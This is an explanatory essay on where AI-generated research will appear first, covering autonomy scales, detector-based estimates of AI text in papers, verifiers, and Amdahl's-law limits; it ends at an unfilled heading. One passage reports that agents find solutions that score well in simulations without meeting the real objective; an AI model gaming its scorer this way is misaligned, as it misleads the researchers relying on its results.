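# Where AI-produced research will appear first, and which obstacles are engineering problems and which are fundamental

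## What counts as research done with or by AI?

AI's role in research ranges from correcting a scientist's English to producing a finished manuscript from a topic. In AI-assisted research, people choose the question and take responsibility for the result, and AI does part of the work. In AI-generated research, AI does every stage from the method to the manuscript, and people at most supply a topic and resources such as computing time, and choose among the outputs. Many projects fall between the two.

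Most current systems run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and produce text or code in reply to an instruction. A research agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it search the literature, write code, run experiments and write up the results. The scaffold, which some researchers call a harness, is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and checks. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) points out that a test of an agent measures the model and the scaffold together. A better scaffold can overcome a reported limit without a new model.

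An agent can work alone for long only if it can check whether it is on the right track. A verifier is anything that makes it possible to check a result reliably and with little effort, such as a test suite for software or a score on data that the model did not see in training. Mathematics has an unusually strict verifier in the proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks each step of a proof written as code. Lean checks only the proof, so someone still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a case from kinetic theory in which human reviewers caught a statement that Lean had accepted but that was trivially true, because a class of objects in it contained only the zero function.

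### One paper, stage by stage

A paper might test whether a small rain-forecasting model does better when trained on the last twenty years of weather records instead of the last sixty. The work passes through seven stages. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, divides the process into eight, with separate stages for figures, for the reply to reviewers, and for posters and talks.

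| Stage | With AI assistance | With AI generation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The researcher has a question and asks a model for objections to it | People name a topic, such as rain forecasting, and the system settles on the question |
| Literature search | The model finds and summarises papers, and the researcher reads the ones that matter | The system searches databases and drops the idea if someone has already published it |
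| Method | The researcher designs the comparison and the model criticises it | The system decides what to train, on which years, and what to measure |
| Experiment or proof | The model writes code to the researcher's specification, or fills in a routine step of a proof | The system writes and runs the code, reads the error messages and tries again, or finds the whole proof |
| Analysis | The model draws plots and suggests a reading, and the researcher decides what the numbers support | The system interprets the results and picks the next experiment |
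| Writing | The model polishes the text or drafts a paragraph from notes | The system writes the manuscript, with figures and references |
| Review | The model looks for gaps before the researcher submits | A second model reviews the draft and the first revises it; people at most choose which drafts to send out |

Few projects fit a single category. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) organised a conference for papers with an AI as first author, and report on it in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. Authors had to declare how much of the work humans and AI did at each of four stages. People did more of the work on hypotheses and experimental design, and AI did more of the analysis and writing.

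*ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building a language model for mathematics and search, rates how independently AI worked on each task and shows the same unevenness, which a single rating for either project would have hidden. The AI ran experiments by itself, planning and iterating within objectives that people had set. But its work on the model's architecture and learning algorithm never rose above the level at which people approve every consequential decision.

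### A scale of human involvement

We have good evidence of what researchers declare for the lower part of the scale. The machine learning conference ICLR (International Conference on Learning Representations) requires a statement on AI use in every submission for 2027. For *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) read 160 of these statements and sorted 159 by the AI's largest contribution. The first four levels below are theirs, and the last two extend the scale upwards.

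1. The AI works on the text: it polishes, translates, formats or looks up literature (61 papers).
2. It also writes or debugs code (37 papers).
3. It also contributes ideas, criticism of the design, interpretation of results or help with proofs, and the authors decide what to do with them (37 papers).
4. It does research work largely on its own, such as running experiments (24 papers).
5. People pose a question, and the AI produces the core of the answer.
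6. People state a scope, in the extreme case in one line, and the AI chooses the questions too.

None of the 159 statements declared that no AI was used. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is an ordinary example from the lower half. The team used AI to convert their draft to another format, copy-edit it, help with code and analyse logs. They verified the outputs at each phase and take full responsibility for the contents.

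At the fourth level, the researcher becomes something like a supervisor. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide for mathematicians and machine learning researchers, describes a person who starts with an idea and a plan that lists goals, measures, constraints and approaches that have already failed. The agent then runs one experiment after another without waiting for approval, while the researcher occasionally checks its report and changes the priorities. If the plan lacks detail, the agent may spend too long on an unproductive direction.

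The clearest case of the fifth level is a paper on "eigenweights", which are certain constants in arithmetic geometry. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent, produced all the mathematics in the eigenweights paper. In a short logged exchange, people asked for the constants for three families of groups, one family at a time, and the agent returned a correct solution each time. People then wrote the final text, on the principle that only a human author can be accountable for a paper. Feng and colleagues class the result as "essentially autonomous", but it misses the definition of AI-generated research given above by one stage, because people wrote the manuscript.

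In the most autonomous case, Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of coding agents a scope, a collection of papers, computing tools and a standing instruction to make progress, but no scientific ideas. The scopes ranged from one topic in quantum optimisation algorithms to a whole field. People still decided when the agents should write papers and which of the agents' own candidate topics they should write about.

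The share of a paper's text written by AI is a poor guide to the paper's place on this scale. Computational Complexity's *AI and Research Papers* (2026), a blog post, anticipates a phase in which researchers supply a sketch of a proof and AI writes the paper from it. The blogger tried this on a minor paper, and it went better than expected. AI may write every sentence of such a paper while a person supplies all the ideas.

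### What "AI wrote a paper" leaves out

The claim that research was done with or by AI fits almost any level of AI involvement. It means little unless readers know who chose the question, who corrected the work, who selected the output for submission, and what standard it met.

The choice of question matters because posing a problem well can be a large part of the achievement. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, lists picking important questions, not merely tractable ones, among the things people still do better. Corrections also matter, since one repair by an expert can turn a failed run into a success. Leysen and colleagues found that most of the statements authors make about the AI's role describe it as having "assisted" or "helped", words that fit any share of the work. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) therefore separates execution from verification in its scale, which includes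 a level where AI carries out substantial parts of a project while people keep the authority to accept or reject the result.

Selection is easier to overlook. If a system writes a hundred manuscripts and people submit the best three, an acceptance is evidence about those three and about the people's judgement, but it is almost no evidence about the other ninety-seven. Feng and colleagues report that the eigenweights paper grew out of a wider trial on research-level problems, and that the agent made no progress on most of them.

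The standard for acceptance also matters. Machine learning conferences publish through a selective main track and through workshops, which are smaller meetings with a lower threshold for acceptance. Sakana AI noted in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* that its system's paper passed peer review at a workshop. Agents4Science used a different process, in which three language models reviewed all 253 complete submissions, human experts read the 79 highest-scoring ones, and the organisers accepted 48. Every accepted paper had an AI as first author, but authors put the AI's share of the work at 95% or more in all four stages for only 14.9% of them.

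A headline can describe two papers in the same words even when AI played completely different roles in them. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) covers a paper on training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method. The artificial life conference ALIFE 2026 accepted that paper as a main conference talk. The researchers used their AI system as a tool and state that they did not submit its unaltered output.

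| Case | Question | Corrections | Selection | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenweights paper, Feng and colleagues | People | None to the mathematics; people wrote the final text | People, from a wider trial | Submitted for publication by March 2026 |
| ALIFE paper, *The Agentic Scientist* | People set the target | People verified and edited | People submitted one paper | Peer review, main conference |
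| Agents' drafts, Gusev and Bernal Neira | Agents, within a scope | None from people; agents reviewed one another's work | People chose which topics became papers, then released everything | None yet; the two researchers had checked only part |

Authors have reasons both to overstate and to understate how much AI contributed. Feng and colleagues observe that AI's proponents gain from exaggerating and that mathematicians attract more attention when they overstate the AI's part. Authors who expect an AI reviewer have a reason to understate it. Leysen and colleagues changed only the AI-use statement in 150 real submissions, and all six of their AI reviewers gave lower average ratings when the statement credited AI with all the work.

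One remedy is a fuller record. Feng and colleagues propose a "human-AI interaction card" that lists who asked what and who supplied each step. They also propose rating results on two axes, autonomy and mathematical significance, with significance ranging from negligible novelty to a landmark breakthrough. They rate the eigenweights paper at the top for autonomy and in the middle for significance, as publishable research.

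### What people had built in advance

Programs that make discoveries are much older than language models. BACON, which Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and two colleagues had developed by the 1980s, searched numerical data for equations that fit, for instance by looking for ratios or products that stay constant. It rediscovered forms of known scientific laws, using data and search rules that people supplied. In the 2000s the robot scientist Adam worked on yeast genetics. It represented competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish among them, ran the experiments with laboratory robotics and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King, who led the project, calls Adam the first machine to find new scientific knowledge through such cycles. Its builders had already engineered the model of the organism, the laboratory tests, the range of possible hypotheses and the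 hardware.

In FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind, a language model proposes programs, an automatic scorer rates them, and the model builds on the best in the next round. These systems found new mathematical constructions and algorithms, but people had to formulate each problem and supply an efficient way to score the answers. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) described the first system to cover the whole process from idea to paper, a pipeline for machine learning research. It generates ideas and discards those too close to existing literature, then plans experiments and runs them in up to five rounds, with up to four attempts to repair code that fails. It writes the paper section by section from its own notes, searches for references, and has a model review the result, all for less than $15 a paper. People gave it a broad direction, a working code template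 for a small experiment, plotting code, a paper skeleton with section headings, and advice on what each section should contain.

### Three kinds of obstacle

According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, the 2025 version of the system no longer needed a template written by people for each experiment. Other obstacles may be harder to remove, and it takes separate tests to tell which kind one is facing. An engineering obstacle is one that known methods can remove with more work, data, computing power or integration, which forecasters often call "schlep". A method obstacle is one that known methods can't remove, however well people apply them, so it needs a new idea. One candidate is the problem of how a machine can invent concepts that its designers did not specify, which King traces back to programs of the 1970s and regards as unsolved. A hard limit is a constraint that no improvement in AI removes,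 such as the years that a clinical trial must follow its patients to see whether they survive.

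## Where is AI assistance already common in published research?

AI-assisted writing became common first in computer science. A Stanford University team led by James Zou used more than 1.1 million papers from 2020 to 2024 to estimate the share of abstracts that a language model had modified. According to the United Nations University's summary of the results, the share in September 2024 was 22.5% in computer science, 18% in electrical engineering and systems science, 12.9% in statistics, 10.3% in biomedicine, 9.8% in physics and 7.8% in mathematics. In computer science, it had been about zero in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

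Several of the later fields have since passed 22.5%, though by other measures. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) examined 1.19 million open-access papers and estimated that 89% of those from December 2025 contain text that a language model wrote or edited. A paper can count even if a model edited only one paragraph. For abstracts alone, they estimate 68%, compared with 31% for the whole of 2024. That 31% is three times the Stanford figure for biomedicine, so part of the apparent jump since the Stanford study comes from the change of method.

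Mathematicians adopted AI assistance late but are now catching up quickly. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) sampled papers with proofs from the preprint server arXiv and ran an AI-text detector on one proof and one paragraph of ordinary prose from each. In August 2026, it flagged 23.1% of the prose passages in mathematics and 17.6% of the proofs. The share of papers containing any AI text is presumably higher, since the detector checked only two passages per paper. In civil and environmental engineering, *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) estimates that 26.9% of abstracts contained AI text in 2025.

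AI assistance still seems to be more common in computer science than in at least one part of physics. *MELD* (2026) introduces another detector and reports the chance that a text from 2026 scores as more AI-like than one from 2016–2022 in the same arXiv category. The chance is 82.7% in computer vision, 81.6% in artificial intelligence and 66.0% in theoretical high-energy physics, compared with 50% if nothing had changed. But the share of texts that the detector flagged in the artificial intelligence category fell during the first half of 2026. Authors may have gone back to writing for themselves, or the detector may be worse at recognising the style of newer models.

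| Field | What the researchers counted | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine, Holzwarth and colleagues | Papers with any AI-altered text | 52% in 2024 | 89% in December 2025 |
| Mathematics, Huang and colleagues | Flagged prose passages | Essentially zero before 2023 | 23.1% in August 2026 |
| Civil and environmental engineering, *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* | Abstracts with AI-like vocabulary | 15.3% in 2024 | 26.9% in 2025 |
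| Artificial intelligence, *MELD* | Flagged texts | 47% in January 2026 | 30% in June 2026 |

The rows are better for seeing trends than for ranking fields, because each team counted something different. Fields also differ in who writes their papers. Holzwarth and colleagues put the 2025 share at 37% for countries where most people speak English natively (28% in the United Kingdom) and at 72% elsewhere (85% in South Korea). A field may therefore look like an early adopter only because many of its authors write in a second language.

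### How researchers estimate the share

Counting disclosures would be the simplest way to measure AI assistance, but it would miss a lot. Andrew Gray, in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025), found signs of language models in over 10% of the 2024 literature and evidence that authors under-report their use. Researchers therefore look for AI assistance in the text itself, either across a whole collection or one passage at a time.

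The first approach relies on words that became much more frequent after 2022. Holzwarth and colleagues track 379 of them, including *delves*, *potential* and *these*. They fit a straight line to each word's frequency in 2018–2022 and extend it to predict how often the word would have appeared without AI. For December 2025, the line predicts that 33% of abstracts would contain *these*, but 50% did. AI can have added the word only to the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it. To produce an excess of 17 points, it must have altered at least 17/67 of all abstracts, or 25%. In general, if q is the observed share of texts with the word and p is the predicted share, AI altered at least (q − p)/(1 − p) of the texts.

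A single word gives a weak lower bound, since many AI-edited abstracts don't contain the word *these*. Holzwarth and colleagues count texts with at least one word from a larger set, and pick the set that gives the highest bound with an acceptable error. With that set, nearly every AI-edited text should contain a marker word, so they use the bound as their estimate.

This makes the result sensitive to the predicted baseline. In their comparison of countries, 83% of full papers contained a marker word in 2022 and 95% did in 2025, from which they derive an AI share of 68% for 2025. If the share of human-written papers with a marker word had risen to 90% by then, for example because authors picked up vocabulary from the AI text they read, the same formula would give 50%. In a simulation, the method recovered the true AI share to within two percentage points, but the simulation took the human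 frequencies as known, so it did not test the extrapolation. Some authors now avoid the marker words, which pushes the estimate down.

Researchers can also have a language model write or revise abstracts, then estimate what mixture of human and AI vocabulary would match the real ones. Two teams that did this for computer science abstracts from early 2024 estimated AI shares of 18% and 35%, because they used different prompts and models. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports Topaz and Bahl's more general objection that a shift in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of how many authors use AI.

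The second approach is to train a classifier on labelled examples and apply it to individual texts. Huang and colleagues cut passages out of papers from 2019–2021, had one of 15 language models fill each gap using the rest of the paper, and trained detectors on the pairs of original and generated passages. Mathematics needed its own detector. Pangram 4, a leading commercial product, caught only 32% of the proofs written by the strongest models when it worked from text extracted from a PDF, while a detector that reads an image of the page caught 92%. Any comparison of fields that relies on a general detector will therefore understate AI use in mathematics. Polished text is another problem, because the team's detectors flagged between 17% and 42% of peer reviews that people had written and AI had only polished.

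The share of papers flagged as AI-written also depends on the length of the passages the detector checks. The organisers of the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2026) ran an earlier version of Pangram on about 970 position papers, for which their rules allowed AI only for copy-editing. Pangram flagged at least 90% of the passages in 42.7% of the papers when passages were 250 to 350 words long, and in 12.7% of the papers when they were about 100 words long. Using shorter passages locates AI text more precisely, but the detector misses more of it. Of ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT, all ten reached the 90% threshold with the longer passages and seven did with the shorter ones.

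#### How false positives distort a low estimate

False positives, which are human texts flagged as AI-written, distort estimates of AI use most when that use is rare. Suppose AI wrote 40 of 1,000 abstracts, and a detector catches 90% of AI texts but also flags 5% of human ones. It would flag 36 AI abstracts and 48 human ones, giving an estimate of 8.4%, more than twice the true 4%. If AI had written 600, the same detector would flag 540 AI abstracts and 20 human ones, giving an estimate of 56%, slightly below the true 60%.

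Researchers can correct for this if they know both error rates. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), which compares review papers with other papers on arXiv, uses a standard correction called the Rogan-Gladen adjustment. It subtracts the false-positive rate from the flagged share, then divides the result by the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. In the example, (8.4 − 5)/(90 − 5) gives back 4%. A researcher who wrongly assumed a false-positive rate of 4% would get 5.1%. But false positives can't explain the figures for mathematics. Huang and colleagues set their threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.01%, and on papers from before ChatGPT the detector flagged 0.008% of proofs and 0.003% of prose.

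### More manuscripts, and less reliable signs of quality

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), writing in *Science*, linked the use of language models to higher output in three large preprint repositories. They inferred from the text which authors had probably begun to use AI, and compared their output with that of authors whose text showed no sign of it. The increase was 36 to 60 percent, depending on the repository.

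The link may be only partly causal. A researcher with three nearly finished projects has a good reason to try a writing aid, and would have posted more papers soon anyway. Prolific authors also give a detector more chances to flag them. At a false-positive rate of 5% per manuscript, someone who never uses AI has a 5% chance of a wrong flag with one manuscript and a 40% chance of at least one with ten. Undetected AI users in the comparison group would have the opposite effect, making the two groups look more alike than they are. More preprints also need not mean more research, since authors can split a project into smaller papers or post work they would not have shared before.

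The evidence on quality is mixed. Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI lowers barriers for non-native English speakers and leads authors to more diverse earlier work. They also found that complex language is becoming an unreliable sign of quality. *MELD* reports that papers whose abstracts looked most AI-like received lower ratings from reviewers. This could be because AI makes papers worse, because authors with weaker work rely on it more, or because reviewers dislike the style.

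### What scientists use AI for, and how much they check

Text analysis misses most of what happens before the writing, so evidence about the rest of the research process comes mainly from surveys. For *AI in science: Early insights* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Their main finding is that AI makes some stages of research easier and so moves the bottleneck to later ones. Among the scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. The other 54% spend a quarter or less, but the figure doesn't show whether this is because the output needs little checking or because they check too little.

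In a 2025 survey of 3,200 researchers by the publisher Elsevier, 58% used AI. *Elsevier reports*, an article in Eindhoven University's news site Cursor, lists the main uses as finding recent research (61%), summarising literature (51%) and preparing grant applications (41%). Respondents preferred to use their own expertise for creative tasks such as formulating a research question. By contrast, the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2025) found that the scientists it studied most often used AI to test ideas, write code and draft papers.

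OpenAI studied 580,000 messages that 1,819 researchers sent to ChatGPT in 2026. More than two thirds of the researchers used it to generate or improve research ideas, according to Al Bayan's *580,000 Messages Reveal the Secrets of Scientists' Use of ChatGPT* (2026), and over half of the messages concerned reading and writing. In an accompanying survey of 251 scientists, about 45% said they had to spend time checking or correcting the answers. The participants had chosen to join a free programme for academics, so they were probably keener on AI than most of their colleagues. OpenAI sorted the messages automatically, without people reading them, so nobody could verify the categories.

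AI has made much less difference at the laboratory bench. R&D World's *New survey shows just 1% report AI’s value in the wet lab* describes a poll at a life sciences conference in London, in which 54% of respondents saw the greatest benefit in teams that prepare regulatory submissions and reports, 21% in research analysis and 1% in the wet lab. Published papers show a milder version of the same pattern. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that AI had altered 68% of passages from Discussion sections and 32% of passages of the same length from Methods sections in December 2025.

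### Papers that use AI as a research method

A separate set of statistics counts papers that mention or apply AI, including conventional machine learning. More than 80,000 natural science publications mentioned AI in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited in The Lowdown Blog's *Science PhD's Double Outperformance of AI But Embrace It For Research* (2026). They made up 6% to 9% of publications, depending on the field, with the highest share in the Earth sciences. Unlike the 89% in biomedicine, these figures include a geology paper that trains a neural network on earthquake records but was written without AI, and exclude a medical paper that used ChatGPT only to polish its Discussion section. The panel forecast of "AI-engaged" papers, which a later section examines, also concerns this wider category.

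*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of papers that use AI. The version that *Nature* accepted covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, chemistry, geology, materials science, medicine and physics. A classifier identified 310,957 of them, or 0.75%, as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts. The most common methods include support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which are much older than ChatGPT. Language models appear only in the last few years, and Hao and colleagues call their results for that period preliminary.

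Scientists who adopt AI publish 3.02 times more papers a year than those who do not, receive 4.84 times more citations, and lead their first project 1.37 years earlier. The advantage in papers and citations persists when Hao and colleagues compare scientists with similar early careers, which makes it less likely that AI simply attracts people who were already successful. The comparison doesn't rule out other differences, such as better-equipped laboratories or better-connected supervisors.

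The result for science as a whole is less encouraging. Hao and colleagues mapped papers as points in a space where similar subjects lie close together, then measured how much of the space batches of papers with and without AI covered. The AI batches covered 4.63% less at the median, and the difference appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. AI adoption was also associated with 22% less engagement between scientists in follow-on work. These results compare two groups of papers, so they don't show that science as a whole has narrowed over time. The AI papers may also lie closer together partly because they share machine learning vocabulary, even when their subjects differ.

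Hao and colleagues also examined why AI use clusters in certain topics. They found that scientists use AI disproportionately in areas where data are already abundant. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority had almost no relation to AI adoption.

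## Which fields should see AI-generated research first, and why?

Hao and colleagues' finding about abundant data helps explain where scientists have adopted AI as a tool. But an AI agent that does every stage of a project also has to check whether its results are right, which takes seconds in some fields and years in others. AI-generated research should therefore appear first in mathematics and machine learning, then in other work that runs entirely on a computer, and much later in laboratory and clinical research.

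Six properties move a field earlier in this order: its results are easy to check, its experiments run on a computer, feedback comes quickly, each attempt costs little, machines can read its literature, and small results are valuable.

### A cheap verifier

When answers are easy to check, companies can train a model more easily, and the model can correct its own mistakes as it works. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores, so something has to score every attempt. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. To meet Wei's conditions, everyone must agree on what a good answer is, a check should take seconds, and many checks should be able to run at once. The score should also track quality closely and rank the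 good answers instead of only passing or failing them. A new diet doesn't meet these conditions, because anyone can propose one in a sentence but it would take years to find out whether it benefits most people.

Wei supports his law by pointing out that AI has solved most benchmarks. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he notes, nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to score, so we can learn little from them about how AI does on tasks that are hard to score.

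An agent can also use the verifier after training, to check its own work. According to *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026), software developers can usually turn a project's whole goal into tests. A bad decision then sets the agent back a few minutes, because the next test run exposes the mistake.

Ryan Greenblatt separates the two uses in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where SWE stands for software engineering. He sorts tasks into three groups (the examples here are only illustrations):

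1. Tasks that the AI can easily check itself. An agent that writes a compiler can run thousands of test programs through it.
2. Tasks that others can readily check, but the AI can't. A company that holds unpublished measurements of protein structures can score a model's predictions against them in training. The model has no such measurements when it later works on a new protein.
3. Tasks that are hard for anyone to check, such as deciding whether a new interpretation of a historical event is right.

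Greenblatt thinks AI does far better when it can check its own work, and that whether somebody else can check it matters much less. He bases this partly on time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In spring 2026, he estimated that the horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on the standard tasks of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He had expected it to be about four times longer.

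How much a task depends on new ideas is a separate dimension in this scheme. An agent can build a large program by fixing one failed test after another, but it can't reach a clever algorithm that way if every small change to the existing one makes it worse. Greenblatt tried both kinds of work with his own scaffold. On two very large software projects, the AI seemed to do as much useful work as a person would in three to twelve months. On an AI research task that was also easy to check, it made between a few days' and just over a week's progress, mostly because it was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. These are one person's estimates on undisclosed tasks, and the research task left less room for improvement because people had already optimised the system. But the contrast suggests that an agent needs more than a verifier to make much progress when the next step requires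 an idea.

### Experiments, feedback and cost

An agent can use a verifier without help only if the experiment runs on a computer. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, observes that almost every stage of software development is digital, including testing, so AI can repeat the whole cycle thousands of times, whereas new drugs and computer chips must be tested physically. *auto-psych* (2026), which describes a system for automating psychology, similarly notes that agents in machine learning can run their own experiments, but in much of science they have to wait for people to run them.

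Simulations let AI agents study some physical questions computationally. However, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that simulations are often crude approximations and that agents are good at finding solutions that score well without meeting the real objective. For example, an agent might design a battery that works only in simulation because the simulator leaves out a side reaction. The researchers recommend using simulations to choose which experiments to run, then running those experiments.

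The faster an agent gets feedback, the more mistakes it can learn from in a given time. If a test takes ten minutes, an agent can run 144 of them in a day, one after another. Testing a crop for drought resistance under realistic conditions takes at least one growing season, and the trials have to cover several climates if the result is to apply widely. More agents can test more varieties in the same season, but they all have to wait for the harvest before they can use its results to design the next trial.

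Cost matters because agents often succeed by trying many times. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. The real chance is lower because attempts by the same model tend to fail in the same ways. A hundred attempts cost $1,000 at $10 each, but $1 million if each is a $10,000 laboratory experiment.

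The verifier has to be reliable as well as inexpensive to run. In this calculation, a hundred attempts would produce about two right answers and 98 wrong ones. A verifier that passed 5% of the wrong answers would let through about five of them, so most of the answers it accepted would be wrong.

The cost of an attempt varies a great deal even within mathematics. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that one 2026 project, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, produced about 31 million tokens of mathematics (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). Another, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, used about 130 billion. By an outside estimate, the larger run would cost an ordinary customer several million to about ten million dollars. Low cost is therefore more of an advantage for routine problems in mathematics than for famous ones.

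### An open literature and useful small results

An agent has to know what others have already done. It can search open preprints, but it may miss papers behind a paywall, and it can't read a letter that nobody has scanned. Gusev and Bernal Neira ask what "new" can mean when agents can't read part of the literature. Failed experiments are especially hard to find because companies often keep them private. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent working only from public data may propose an experiment that a company has already tried and abandoned. Repeating someone's work wastes computing time in mathematics, and in a laboratory it also wastes materials and months of work.

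Fields that value small results should see AI-generated research earlier, because those results suit what agents are good at. Most scientific progress comes from incremental work, and Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that agents can already do much of that work in theoretical fields. A modest improvement to a known bound or training method may need little more than persistence. In a field that rewards only new concepts, the same agent could work just as long and have nothing to publish.

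### How much faster a field can go

The six properties affect some stages of a project more than others, which limits how much AI can speed up the whole. Suppose that a project used to take one unit of time and that AI accelerates a share f of the work by a factor s. The accelerated part now takes f/s and the rest still takes 1 − f, so the project takes (1 − f) + f/s. The overall speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

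speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, and *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies it to scientific progress. If AI makes 90% of the work ten times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original time, so it runs about 5.3 times faster. If AI makes only 30% of the work ten times faster, the project takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 of the original time, and the speed-up is about 1.4. However fast AI becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of the work that AI accelerates. This limit is 10 in the first example and 1.43 in the second. In the second, automating another stage would help more than making AI faster. Raising f from 0.3 to 0.5 at the same tenfold factor gives a speed-up of 1.8.

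In a harsher example from Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, so doing both a hundred times faster saves less than 5% of the total.

The formula assumes that every stage needs as much work as before, which may be too strict, because better decisions at one stage can reduce the work at another. For example, an agent that chooses experiments very well needs fewer of them. *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, an online discussion of AI forecasts, also allows for this exception.

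Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models this possibility for a laboratory with a fixed budget. A parameter θ, always below zero, sets how badly a shortage of one kind of work holds back the rest. If f is the share of tasks that machines do and s is how much more they produce per dollar than people, his growth equation implies that progress compared with all-human research rises by a factor of

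(1 − f + f/s^ρ)^(−1/ρ), where ρ = θ/(θ − 1)

When nothing can substitute for anything else, ρ is 1 and the formula reduces to the simple one. With a weaker bottleneck of θ = −1, ρ is ½, and the results for the two examples rise from 5.3 to 6.8 and from 1.4 to 1.6. The ceilings rise more, from 10 to 100 for f = 0.9 and from 1.43 to 2.04 for f = 0.3. Weaker bottlenecks therefore widen the gap between fields.

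The values of f here are illustrative. *AI's most important number has never been measured*, an essay on the same law, treats the share of work that AI can't accelerate as the number the whole argument depends on. The formula limits how fast results arrive, not how much of the work AI does. If robots looked after a six-month cell culture, AI could do every stage of the study, but the paper would still take more than six months.

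### A predicted order

The table ranks seven fields mainly by how much time and money it takes to reliably check one attempt. If an agent can't do that check, its other advantages only help it produce more unchecked claims.

| Predicted order | Verifier | Runs on a computer | Time to a trustworthy check | Cost per attempt | Literature open to machines | Value of small results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
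| 1. Pure mathematics | Strong: proof assistant | Yes | Seconds to days | Usually low | Mostly | Medium |
| 2. Machine learning | Good: score on unseen data | Yes | Minutes to weeks | Low for small models, very high for large ones | Mostly | High |
| 3. Computational physics | Partial: tests the calculation, not the assumptions | Yes | Hours to weeks | Low to high | Mostly | Medium |
| 4. Secondary analysis of public data | Weak: tests the code, not the causal claim | Yes | Weeks | Low | Partly | High |
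| 5. Wet-lab biology | Good but slow: experiment | Rarely | Weeks to months | High | Partly | Medium |
| 6. Archival history | Weak: expert reading | Only with scanned sources | Months | Medium | Little | Medium |
| 7. Clinical research | Good but slow: trial | No | Years | Very high | Partly | High |

The whole archival history row, all the times and the last two columns are judgments. For the other six fields, the ratings for verifiers, computer work and cost draw on Tomašev and colleagues and *AutoResearch AI*, but neither source uses this scale.

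Mathematics should see AI-generated research first, with machine learning a close second. Mathematics leads because a proof assistant can settle whether a proof is correct, whereas a higher score in machine learning may come from luck or a flaw in the test. But machine learning could produce a larger number of complete papers, since a small gain on a benchmark can be enough for a paper and many of the people who build research agents work in that field. The more expensive machine learning research should come later. Greenblatt notes that research at AI companies usually needs either costly experiments or a lot of judgment, and that only parts of it, such as writing a faster version of a precisely specified experiment, are easy to check.

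Secondary analysis comes fourth, and its place is the most open to dispute. In an afternoon, an agent can download a public health survey, test a hundred associations and write up the strongest, and the code will run whether or not that association means anything. Tomašev and colleagues explain that data about what happened under past conditions show correlations, and that establishing a cause takes further assumptions or an experiment. *AutoResearch AI* therefore puts economics and the social sciences in its lowest group, together with medicine, even though they have plenty of data. Ranked by number of manuscripts, secondary analysis might come much earlier than fourth. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientist systems, finds that agents can often produce research before the field has a reliable way to judge it.

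Archival history ranks ahead of clinical research only because scanning can make documents available to an agent, while nothing can shorten the years of follow-up that a treatment for a chronic disease may need. The order could easily be reversed for questions that depend on unscanned papers in a local archive.

Others put similar fields at the top of the list. Tomašev and colleagues say that formal and theoretical disciplines may accelerate first, and Gusev and Bernal Neira expect agents to move far ahead of people in some fields, probably starting with mathematics. Both groups wrote in September 2026, when AI had already produced prominent results in mathematics, so their agreement is a weak test of the theory, and the predictions in the lower half of the table will test it better.

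### Verifiable results are not always important

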